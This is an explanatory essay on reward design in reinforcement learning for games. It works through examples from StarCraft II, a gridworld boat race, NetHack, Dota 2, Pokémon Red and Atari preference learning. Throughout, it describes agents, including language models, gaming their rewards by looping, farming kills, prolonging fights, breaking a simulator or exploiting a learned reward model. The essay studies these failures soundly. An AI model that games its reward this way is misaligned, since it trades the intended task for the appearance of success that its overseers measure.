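*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) rewards the agent at each step for the change in supply difference, which is how much larger its forces are than the enemy's. Destroying enemy units therefore earns as much as building units of equal supply. Over a game, the rewards add up to the final supply difference. An agent can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing and rebuilding the same units, because each loss cancels the earlier gain.

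Designers who create their own scoring can easily reintroduce the problem. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), an agent gets 10 points for winning and 0.3 each time it harvests or returns resources. Ignoring discounting, 34 of these actions earn more than a win. The researchers acknowledge that their frequent rewards "need not rank policies identically to win rate".

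DeepMind trained its later agent, AlphaStar, to win. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it placed above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. It then used reinforcement learning to maximise its win rate against a large, changing group of other trained agents.

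AlphaStar had auxiliary rewards for playing like a human. In part of its training, it got a reward for following a strategy taken from human games, such as the order in which a player had put up buildings. It was also penalized whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the policy that had learned by imitation.

*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent with a reward modelled on AlphaStar's. Its main agent always trained on the win-or-loss reward, while each reward for matching a human strategy had only a 25% chance of being active. Rewards were not discounted, which favours farming, but the reward for matching a fixed build order is probably hard to farm because an agent can't get closer than an exact match.

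AlphaStar's success can't be credited to its reward alone, because it also depended heavily on human data. In a smaller comparison, a version trained without human data reached a rating of 149, while the version that made full use of human data reached 1,540. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418. Learning StarCraft from scratch was evidently very hard even when training aimed at winning, which fits the view that the 2017 agents had failed to learn.

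### A boat race small enough to calculate

CoastRunners and StarCraft II are too complicated for anyone to work out the best policy exactly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of the CoastRunners problem in which the best policy takes only a few lines to calculate.

The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The four cells between the corners are tiles with arrows pointing clockwise. The agent starts in the top left corner and makes 100 moves. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. The designers want the agent to go around the track as fast as possible, and they measure this with a separate number that the agent never sees. In DeepMind's published code, *ai safety gridworlds*, each clockwise move adds 1 to this number and any other move subtracts 1.

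An agent going around the track alternates between arrow tiles and corners, gaining 2 points when it enters an arrow tile and losing 1 when it moves to the next corner. It can also step back from an arrow tile to the corner it came from and enter the same tile again.

| Policy | Rewards, step by step | Visible return over 100 steps | Hidden measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the track | +2, −1, +2, −1, … | 50 | 100 |
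| Step on and off one arrow tile | +2, −1, +2, −1, … | 50 | 0 |

In the gridworld, stepping back and forth earns the same reward at every step as going around, so the two policies tie at any discount factor. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling scored more than a normal finish. The gridworld also has no finish line, so racing properly doesn't stop the agent from earning more reward.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. They ran each algorithm 20 times, for a million steps per run, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both kinds of agent learned to collect a high visible reward and went back and forth instead of completing the race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which used another algorithm, PPO, says that an agent trained only on the visible reward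 finds the same trick by itself. The researchers trained agents on the hidden measure instead to get them to go around the track.

The two policies earn the same reward, so the reward can't explain why the agents chose one over the other. They probably chose stepping back and forth because it is easier to learn. It requires the right action in only two cells, while a lap requires it in all eight. Once an agent has learned the easier routine, switching to laps wouldn't increase its visible reward. Leike and colleagues concede that the test may seem unfair, and ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth isn't an equally valid way to earn the reward.

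### Language models in the boat race

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) put language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, in the same gridworlds. A model received the grid as text and replied with a move. Episodes lasted 50 steps instead of 100, so in the boat race the visible return could reach at most 25 and the hidden measure at most 50.

The researchers tested four models as they were, over 100 episodes each, and trained four smaller ones. The table gives the boat-race averages for the untrained models and approximate results for the two largest trained models.

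| Model | Visible return | Hidden measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and came close to the maximum on both measures. GPT-5-mini made some progress around the track, but in one episode it moved back and forth between two cells from about step 36 onwards. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as exploiting the reward, but their prompts contained only the grid, the available actions and a short history of recent moves, with no mention of reward. GPT-5-mini could hardly have been pursuing points it was never shown, so it may just have got stuck.

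Uncertainty about the task also contributed. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score on the hidden measure rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version achieved without being told. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty with a prompt that states the points for arrow tiles and the penalty for each step, and tells the model to maximise its reward over 20 steps. A model that went back and forth under that prompt would at least be responding to the reward, although the tie would remain.

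The training experiments are a better comparison with CoastRunners because the visible reward shaped the models' behaviour in them. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, in which a model plays several episodes from the same start and training makes the moves from the higher-scoring episodes more likely. Before training, the models' visible returns in the boat race averaged between −24 and −36. After training, models of every size went back and forth on a single arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter run early to save computing costs.

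They attribute this to an exploration failure. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they think it settles on a rewarding routine before it tries a full lap. Larger models did no better. A bonus for more varied output had no effect at a low setting and made training collapse at a high one. The researchers also tried a finer method of assigning credit to individual moves, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer history of past moves, but report those results only for other gridworlds.

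Poor exploration could explain why the models found the back-and-forth routine first, but not why they kept to it, since completing laps would have earned them the same visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao call completing laps the globally optimal policy and put the highest visible return at about 50, but that figure fits the original 100-step episodes. Their own episodes had 50 steps, so the correct maximum is 25, and the trained models' return of about 22 was already close to it.

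The 2026 experiment therefore reproduces the CoastRunners agent's behaviour but not the fault in its reward. A longer track would reproduce both. With twelve cells and the same four arrows, a full lap would net zero points, while stepping back and forth would still earn half a point per step. Even an agent that had tried every route would then score higher by not racing.

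## Points for kills

Kills are the most common side reward in combat games. The game usually counts them already, players can rarely win without some fighting, and a beginner gets a few kills by accident, as the untrained agent in the ten-cell corridor did.

A typical game has many kills for each win, so even small rewards for kills add up. Agents also learn to fight early in training, before they have discovered the value of winning. If new enemies replace the dead ones, an agent can keep collecting these rewards for as long as it stays.

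Designers can also easily reward the same kill more than once. In many games a dead enemy raises the score or leaves behind gold and experience, and a designer who rewards those as well as the kill counts one event two or three times. The break-even win reward is proportional to the reward per kill, so in the long corridor at $\gamma = 0.99$, doubling the reward per kill raises the break-even win reward from about 15.6 to 31.3.

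### Agents that prolong the fight

Rewarding damage instead of kills can make an agent avoid killing. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. Its designers rewarded the agents for removing enemy units' hit points and shield points. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to finish these units off, let their shields recover and then shot the shields down again.

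Suppose an enemy has 50 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it immediately earns 100 points for damage, but each time the shield fully recovers, the agents can earn another 50 by depleting it again. Killing the enemy ends this reward, just as walking out of the exit does in the corridor. The designers rewarded damage because it happens more often than victory, but they overlooked that shield recovery let the agents earn points repeatedly from the same unit. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

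### NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game released in 1987. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon about fifty levels deep and carry it back out. Players call this ascending, and it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. Ascending is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that would have no reward to learn from, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching deeper levels.

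The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge accepted programs of any kind, trained or written by hand. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins) and broke ties by median score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). No program ascended in over half a million games, so median score decided the ranking. Their report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, says that many entrants chose to "camp" in the early levels, killing monsters for points instead of going deeper.

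Although this looks like farming in the corridor, the programs camped because they were not good enough to win. Winning scores far more than camping did. The best program had a median score of 5,300, while Hambro and colleagues put the lowest possible score for a winning game at 12,200 and the average over 20,000 winning human games at 6.98 million.

Agents also can't camp forever in NetHack, because they run out of food if they never explore. Hambro and colleagues think this helps explain why so many of the programs' characters starved. The highest scores, above 100,000, came from games in which a program had gone more than 20 levels down. Entrants still had a reason to keep their programs on the upper levels, because the contest assigned characters at random, including weak ones such as the Tourist. Keeping those characters alive was the surest way to raise a median score.

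An agent that learns with discounting, though, has almost no incentive to pursue a distant win, even when winning gives the highest total score. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 50,000 steps away has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Seven million points at that distance are worth less than one point now, so the agent gains more from killing a monster in the next room.

Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to camp. The organisers, however, describe camping as the entrants' choice, and the three highest-ranked programs followed hand-written rules. Much of the camping may therefore have been a decision by entrants who wanted to rank higher. They had the same incentive as a learning agent, but the contest is weaker evidence about training than Dharna and colleagues' later account suggests.

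In the written version of TWIML AI's interview *Advancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with NetHack with Tim Rocktäschel* (October 2021), Rocktäschel, one of the organisers, says that in training, an agent rewarded for killing and for descending "completely berserk tries to kill everything in their path". It also runs down the levels as fast as it can, without trying to get stronger for later.

This agent kept descending towards the amulet instead of farming, but in a way that would get it killed long before it arrived. Both rewards were for things that a winning player does, but not for the slow preparation that makes winning possible. Rocktäschel's team instead rewarded exploring, finding items and meeting new things. Their agents then got deeper, found secret doors, avoided dangerous monsters and ate when they needed to. The interview includes no figures for either version. Exploration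 rewards can also go wrong, as can the language-model rewards that other researchers have tried in NetHack.

### Doom deathmatch, where kills are the goal

Staying in one place and killing whatever turns up is a failure in NetHack but may be a decent strategy in a Doom deathmatch. Doom is a first-person shooter, and a deathmatch is a timed fight in which the final score is kills minus suicides. Suicides are common because a rocket fired at close range can kill the player who fired it.

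When kills decide the winner, a reward for kills is a reward for winning, and side rewards are those given for anything else. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) found the score alone too sparse to learn from, since an agent has to find an enemy and hit it with a slow-moving rocket before it earns anything. They added rewards for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and penalties for losing health and for shooting.

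Lample and Chaplot's first agents fired constantly, which could hit an enemy that stepped into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and a large one stopped them from firing at all. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents couldn't recognise enemies reliably, in which case they couldn't learn when to shoot from any penalty. The researchers then trained the network to also predict whether an enemy was on the screen. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4 with this addition and below 2 without it.

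The agent also camped, staying in one area and waiting for enemies. To reduce this, the researchers split the work between two networks, one for fighting and one for navigation. The navigation network learned on a map with no enemies, where it earned points for picking up items and for distance travelled. In the actual game, it took over only when no enemy was in sight or the agent had run out of ammunition. The fighting network also earned points for pickups, but not for distance.

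The table shows 15 minutes of play per map against the game's built-in opponents. The figures for unfamiliar maps are averages over three maps, and the differences are calculated from the published counts.

| Agent | Items collected | Kills | Suicides | Kills minus suicides | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar map, fighting network only | 14 | 167 | 15 | 152 | 4.64 |
| Familiar map, both networks | 46 | 138 | 10 | 128 | 5.52 |
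| Unfamiliar maps, fighting network only | 62.3 | 32.0 | 0.3 | 31.7 | 3.12 |
| Unfamiliar maps, both networks | 94.7 | 43.0 | 1.3 | 41.7 | 6.94 |

On unfamiliar maps, the agent started with a weak pistol and needed better weapons. The navigation network increased its kills, score and ratio of kills to deaths there, but also its suicides. On the familiar map, the network improved the ratio of kills to deaths, which Lample and Chaplot used as their main measure, but the deathmatch score fell from 152 to 128. That map was small and crowded, so an agent could find plenty of enemies without searching. The agent with the navigation network may have collected items when it could have been shooting. The drop could also be chance, since the test covered only 15 minutes of play on one map.

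Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, trained agents in a similar deathmatch, where enemies kept appearing and the goal was to kill them. They added a reward of 0.1 for each hit on an enemy and each pickup. Here too, a hit that leads to a kill earns two rewards, but both push the agent towards the goal. The extra rewards did little alone. Across five training runs per method, the significant gains came from combining them with separate networks for fighting and navigation and with forcing the agent, during training, to shoot whenever an enemy was in its sights.

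### How OpenAI Five kept kill income in check

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. Heroes grow stronger with gold and experience, which they earn by killing computer-controlled creatures and enemy heroes. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions for each hero.

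OpenAI's system for the game, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published its full reward function. These are the parts that bear most on kills:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
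| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |

The penalty for killing an enemy hero corrects for double counting. A kill already brings in a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards, so Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 to bring the total down. They also subtracted 0.16 for last hits, the killing blows on computer-controlled creatures, which leaves a net reward of about 0.4.

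Three further rules change what a kill is worth. The first makes the rewards zero-sum, by subtracting from each hero's reward the average reward of the five enemies. The second, called team spirit, shares rewards within a team. If $\rho_i$ is a hero's own reward, $\bar\rho$ the team average and $\tau$ the team spirit, then the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

At $\tau = 0$ each hero keeps the reward it earns, and at $\tau = 1$ the team splits all rewards equally. OpenAI Five started at 0.3 and ended at 1. The third rule multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes since the game began.

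Suppose a kill gives the killer 300 gold and 400 experience. The gold is worth 1.8 points and the experience 0.8, for a total of 2.6, not counting the separate rewards for health lost in the fight.

| Stage of the calculation | Killer | Each teammate | Victim | Each of the victim's teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and experience | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the penalties for killing and dying | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
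| After subtracting the enemy average | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| With team spirit at 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.32 | −1.16 | −0.46 |
| With team spirit at 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The same, 20 minutes into the game | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The subtraction matters most when two teams trade kills. If each side kills one enemy hero, each earns 2.0 points and loses 1.0 for its own death, so without the subtraction both would gain 1.0. OpenAI Five learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, and the copies could have all raised their rewards by killing each other throughout the game. With the subtraction, an even trade gives neither team a net reward. A team can still gain by repeatedly killing a weaker one, but this is less likely when both teams are about equally good.

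The time factor works like a second discount factor that applies to side rewards but not to the win. With team spirit at 1, a win is worth about 8 kills to each hero at the start of the game, 23 after 20 minutes and 64 after 40 minutes. A team that made one kill every minute from the twentieth minute on, forever, would earn about 4.3 points per hero, less than the 5 for winning. Without the time factor or discounting, the total reward from those kills would grow without limit.

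Berner and colleagues introduced the factor for a different reason. Heroes grow so powerful that the last part of a game produces far more reward than the first, and training would otherwise concentrate on the end. The factor may therefore do little more than cancel this growth, and the value of real kills probably doesn't fade as quickly as in this example.

The win reward was also too far off to guide the agent for much of the game. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by its horizon, the length of one step divided by $1-\gamma$. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win ten minutes away is worth about 0.18 points to each hero, less than a third of the reward for a kill at the start of the game. With the 840 seconds that OpenAI Five eventually reached, it is worth about 2.4. In a separate test, lengthening a trained agent's horizon raised its win rate. The longest horizons in that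 test were between 6 and 12 minutes. Raising the discount factor beyond a certain point favoured farming in the long corridor, but it did not do so here, at least over that range.

This is probably because so many of the other rewards were for things that also helped the team win. Every hero gets 6 points when the team destroys a barracks, which is more than for winning. But a team can destroy each barracks only once, and doing so helps it win, so this bonus carries little of the risk of the treasure room described earlier. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

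The agents still sometimes drifted towards fighting. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together on one of the three paths between the bases and fight any opponents who came near. This brought more reward in the short term but less later, because the heroes gave up the resources on the other two paths. The team added a penalty of 0.15 per second for heroes outside their assigned paths, though a later comparison suggested it may not have been necessary.

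A debugging accident showed that the agent could become more likely to win without earning more reward. A team member found that when 128 of the network's learned numbers were set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not produced the improvement.

### Training on wins alone

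Berner and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded only for the game's result. They rated it with TrueSkill, which estimates skill from game results. On their scale, an agent playing at random is rated 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of the time. The win-only agent reached 155. A scripted program that can defeat beginners but not amateurs is rated about 100, so the agent would beat it in practically every game.

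The researchers were surprised, because they had called the extra rewards important for successful training. Dota 2 should be close to a worst case for a sparse reward, since the agent gets only one result after about 20,000 decisions. But as in chess, playing against a copy of itself gives the agent wins to learn from, and it only has to work out which decisions led to them.

Without the side rewards, the agent needed far more games to reach the same rating as one with the full reward function. It played the opening less well, though it learned to coordinate fights near the end. Its rating was about 100 points below that of the version that beat the world champions, but that version had vastly more training, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward. The experiment was small, and the researchers also changed the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, because a reward at the end of the game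 would otherwise have been discounted to almost nothing.

The run shows that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 reasonably well without any points for kills. It doesn't show whether a win-only agent could have reached championship level with the same ten months of training. In two-sided games, side rewards may therefore mainly save computing time, so it is practical to train a win-only agent first and then check whether adding points improves the win rate. This isn't practical in NetHack, because an untrained agent there practically never wins.

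## Bonuses for exploring and levelling, and rewards learned from feedback

In long adventure games, designers often reward signs of progress, such as reaching new places, gaining levels and completing errands. Two studies of the same game show how these rewards can hold an agent back, even though they seem safer than points for kills because a player who keeps exploring and getting stronger usually makes progress.

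### Four rewards in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game, the player explores a large world, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them by fighting. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent has to beat Brock, the first gym leader, and get through Mt. Moon, a maze of caves, to reach Cerulean City. There it should beat a second gym leader, Misty, and complete an errand for a character named Bill.

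An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps, and every completed event adds 2,048 more. Events include important battles, quest steps and certain conversations. The agent earns four kinds of reward:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes an event | 2 |
| Reaches a map square for the first time in the episode | 0.005 |
| Restores health | 2.5 times the fraction of a Pokémon's full health restored |
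| Raises the combined level of its Pokémon | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22, then 0.125 per level |

The level reward drops after 22 to discourage agents from repeatedly fighting weak wild Pokémon. The healing reward has no similar limit. An agent earns it when health goes up and loses nothing when health goes down, so it can keep earning the reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healed. Restoring a fifth of one Pokémon's health four times earns as much as an event.

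Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur found a way to do this almost indefinitely. In Mt. Moon they fought wild Zubats, which can heal themselves during a fight. Bulbasaur also has a healing move, so the battles went on for a long time and the agent kept collecting rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent visited a Pokémon Center, which restores health, and collected another reward there. In three other experiments, including the one with Charmander, the agent in at least one training run in five did something similar by fighting wild Pokémon near its starting town and going back to the player's mother to be healed.

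The table gives average results over five training runs for each version, at the best point in training.

| Starting Pokémon and rewards | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all four rewards | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 |
| Squirtle, no level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 |
| Squirtle, no reward for new squares | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
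| Squirtle, ten times the reward for new squares | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Charmander, all four rewards | 69% | 53% | 2% | 26 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 88% | 0% | 3 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 |

The standard Squirtle agent completed Bill's errand in 11% of episodes and never finished everything in Cerulean City. Skilled human players did so in all 30 of their playthroughs.

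Pleines and colleagues don't compare the returns from farming and from making progress, but their discount factor of 0.997 suggests why farming was attractive. An event 2,000 steps away is worth about 0.005 now, the same as one new map square. Suppose an agent that makes progress completes an event every 500 steps, while a farming agent regains a fifth of one Pokémon's health every 100 steps. If both continued forever, the total discounted reward, leaving out other rewards, would be 0.57 for progress and 1.43 for farming. These rates are invented, but the agent making progress would have to complete events much faster to earn as much as the farming agent.

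The same healing reward did little harm to most Squirtle agents, which lack Bulbasaur's easy source of repeated healing. Removing the reward made them worse at beating Misty, and they stopped using Pokémon Centers. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game sends the player back to the last Center visited, or home if there was none. The agents fainted eight to ten times per episode, so they spent many steps walking back from their starting town.

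The reward for new squares can't be farmed in this way, because each square gives a reward only once per episode. Without it, agents visited about 35 squares and reached none of the milestones. But the reward can still crowd out other goals before it runs out. When the researchers made it ten times larger, forty new squares earned as much as an event, and the agents rarely beat Brock. When they also fixed the episode length at 81,920 steps, an agent with this larger reward did reach Cerulean City, but it avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking.

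Agents without the level reward had the best average result, reaching 4.6 of the seven milestones compared with 4.2, although the difference is small relative to the variation between runs. They gained enough experience from story battles, but they ran away from wild Pokémon and caught fewer of them, which Pleines and colleagues expect to hurt later in the game.

The event reward also had a flaw. It gave 2 points for the badge earned by defeating Misty, the same as for an optional item from a passer-by. Misty is hard to beat, and the agents could reach the next city without beating her, so they often skipped the fight. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need a stronger reward.

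Discounting also affected the agents' first decision. When they could choose a starting Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one button press closer, so choosing it brought the immediate reward one step sooner, an advantage of 0.3%. The fight with Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, so its reward was discounted to almost nothing.

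### Pacing between two tiles

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers three short tasks from the start of the same game: leaving the player's house, reaching tall grass, and winning the first battle against a rival. In early experiments, the agents paced between two tiles because moving earned a small reward even when it led nowhere.

Those points may have come from a term in the published reward table that gives 0.2 points per tile of distance moved, whether or not the tile is new. If that term was active, moving 100 tiles earned 20 points, the same as reaching tall grass. At the agent's discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would be worth about 200 points.

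The researchers kept the movement rewards and added penalties for three signs of looping:

- The agent visits a tile more than three times in an episode, with a larger penalty after five visits.
- Its last 20 actions contain a repetitive pattern, such as alternating between two buttons.
- It keeps coming back to within a small distance of a recent position.

Most penalties were between 0.02 and 0.2, so the largest of these could cancel the distance reward for one pace. A similar set of penalties discouraged agents from pressing the same button repeatedly, after larger ones had made training unstable. The researchers also removed the Start and Select buttons because one agent had learned to go downstairs and save the game.

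Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share of loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. This measure counts nearly the same behaviour that the penalties punish, so the drop mainly confirms that agents learned to avoid the penalties. After training, agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and beat the rival in about half. The researchers give no success rates for agents without the penalties, so it is unclear how much the reduced looping helped with these tasks.

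A separate change dealt with the agents' lack of memory. A bonus for first visits depends on where the agent has already been, so an agent that sees only the current screen can't tell which tiles would still earn the bonus. When Mudireddy and Patibandla added an image marking visited tiles, the agents' coverage of the starting town rose from 12% to 41%. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a similar image.

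### Novelty that never runs out

Counting visited squares is easy when a program can read the player's coordinates. In other games, researchers often measure novelty by prediction error. A second network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's bonus grows with the error. Familiar places become predictable and stop earning a bonus, which encourages the agent to explore new ones.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained on a curiosity bonus alone learned to play many Atari games, probably because game designers lead players forward with new things to see. In two-player Pong, the same bonus produced agents that kept rallies going. Those agents had no reward for winning, but one would have had to exceed the bonus from a long rally to make them play to win.

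The bonus fails to run out when what comes next is random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a maze contains a television that switches to one of 1,000 pictures at random each time the agent presses a button. Even a perfect prediction model can only give every picture a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the picture that appeared, its expected value is the entropy of the television:

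$$-\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{1}{1000}\ln\frac{1}{1000} = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9.$$

The agent earns about 6.9 points for every step it watches the screen, however long it stays, while the reward for walking through a corridor shrinks with each visit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the screen's rewards have a discounted total of about 684 points, so the maze's exit would have to be worth hundreds of points to compete. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the result as an agent that stands still in front of the screen.

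*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a weak prediction model or hidden information can make a predictable game look random, which has the same effect as real randomness.

The problem has existed since the method was introduced, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. A later version of the method predicted only the features of the screen that the agent's actions could affect, so it ignored a television that changed by itself. This version failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control, because the agent's actions could then change the television.

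Random network distillation, the method that followed, bases its bonus on the current screen instead of predicting the next one. A network with fixed random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The bonus is the second network's error, so it shrinks as the agent sees the same pictures again. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever.

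*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a three-dimensional maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. Watching it earned the largest bonuses, and agents with random network distillation did no better than agents with no novelty bonus. Researchers put these televisions in their mazes deliberately, so the tests provide little evidence about how often ordinary games contain such a trap. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described the problem as a long-standing challenge, and proposed rewarding agents for improving their predictions instead of for prediction error.

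### Rewards learned from comparing clips

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues hid the scores of nine Atari games from the agent and instead trained it on a reward learned from choices between short clips.

The agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player. It then played by itself, and an annotator compared pairs of clips from its games, each about 1.7 seconds or 25 steps long, and chose the better one. A second network, called the reward model, learned a reward for each moment of play from these choices. If $R(A)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $A$, the model assumes that

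$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

While the agent trained on the predicted rewards, the annotator compared clips of the agent's latest play, up to 6,800 pairs in a run. In most experiments the annotator was a program that chose between clips based on the true game score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the real one.

A choice between two clips doesn't reveal which of the 25 steps earned the points. A model that predicts the reward a few steps too early can therefore fit the choices almost as well as an accurate one. If the agent can repeat the steps just before scoring without going on to score, it can collect the predicted reward again and again.

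Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues, discussing means treated as ends, describe an agent that stayed on the top rung of a ladder near the key. In the detective game Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window. According to captions to the researchers' videos, collected in the public list *Specification Gaming Examples*, the reward model rewarded movements that seemed about to grab the key or catch the suspect. In Hero, it rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider.

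Taking the key would have ended these rewards, since the agent would have had no key left to approach. As with the respawning enemies in the long corridor, receiving a false reward every ten steps is worth about 9.5 times as much as receiving it once, at the discount factor of 0.99 used here. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agent, so play looked like one endless episode and no time limit capped the total.

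Hiding the end of the game also caused a failure in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and brings divers to the surface. The agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had put a small penalty on losing the game, but the reward from extra time for shooting outweighed that penalty. The comparisons also did not show how much more the divers were worth than the enemies. The agent averaged about 500 points, while a similar agent trained on the true score, with far more feedback, averaged 12,400.

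The reward hacking did not persist when the annotator kept comparing clips during training. Once an agent lingered by the key often enough, clips of this behavior came up for comparison, the annotator preferred the other clips, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a person in the training loop is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. However, a program did most of the annotating, so the results are stronger evidence that an accurate annotator prevents reward hacking than that a human one does.

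Human annotators introduced new side rewards. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

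### A language model's preferences in NetHack

People can compare only a limited number of clips, so *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as the annotator for NetHack, the dungeon game of the 2021 challenge. The game shows a short text message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from another agent's games and gave them in pairs to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each pair, the model chose the message that reflected better play, or neither.

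As in the Atari experiments, a second network turned the choices into a reward for each message. The researchers then set low rewards to zero and divided the rest by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode and $\beta$ sets how fast repeats lose value. With $\beta = 1$, the tenth appearance earns a tenth of the reward of the first. If the long corridor's designer treated kills the same way, farming them forever at $\gamma = 0.999$ would be worth 4.6 points instead of 99.5.

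Agents trained only on the language model's reward got a higher NetHack score than agents trained on the score itself. The score-trained agents hurried down to levels they were too weak for, while the others killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues think it helped that the language model favoured events that tend to lead to progress, like opening a door. The Atari reward models had also rewarded steps that lead to a reward, but the amount they gave never shrank.

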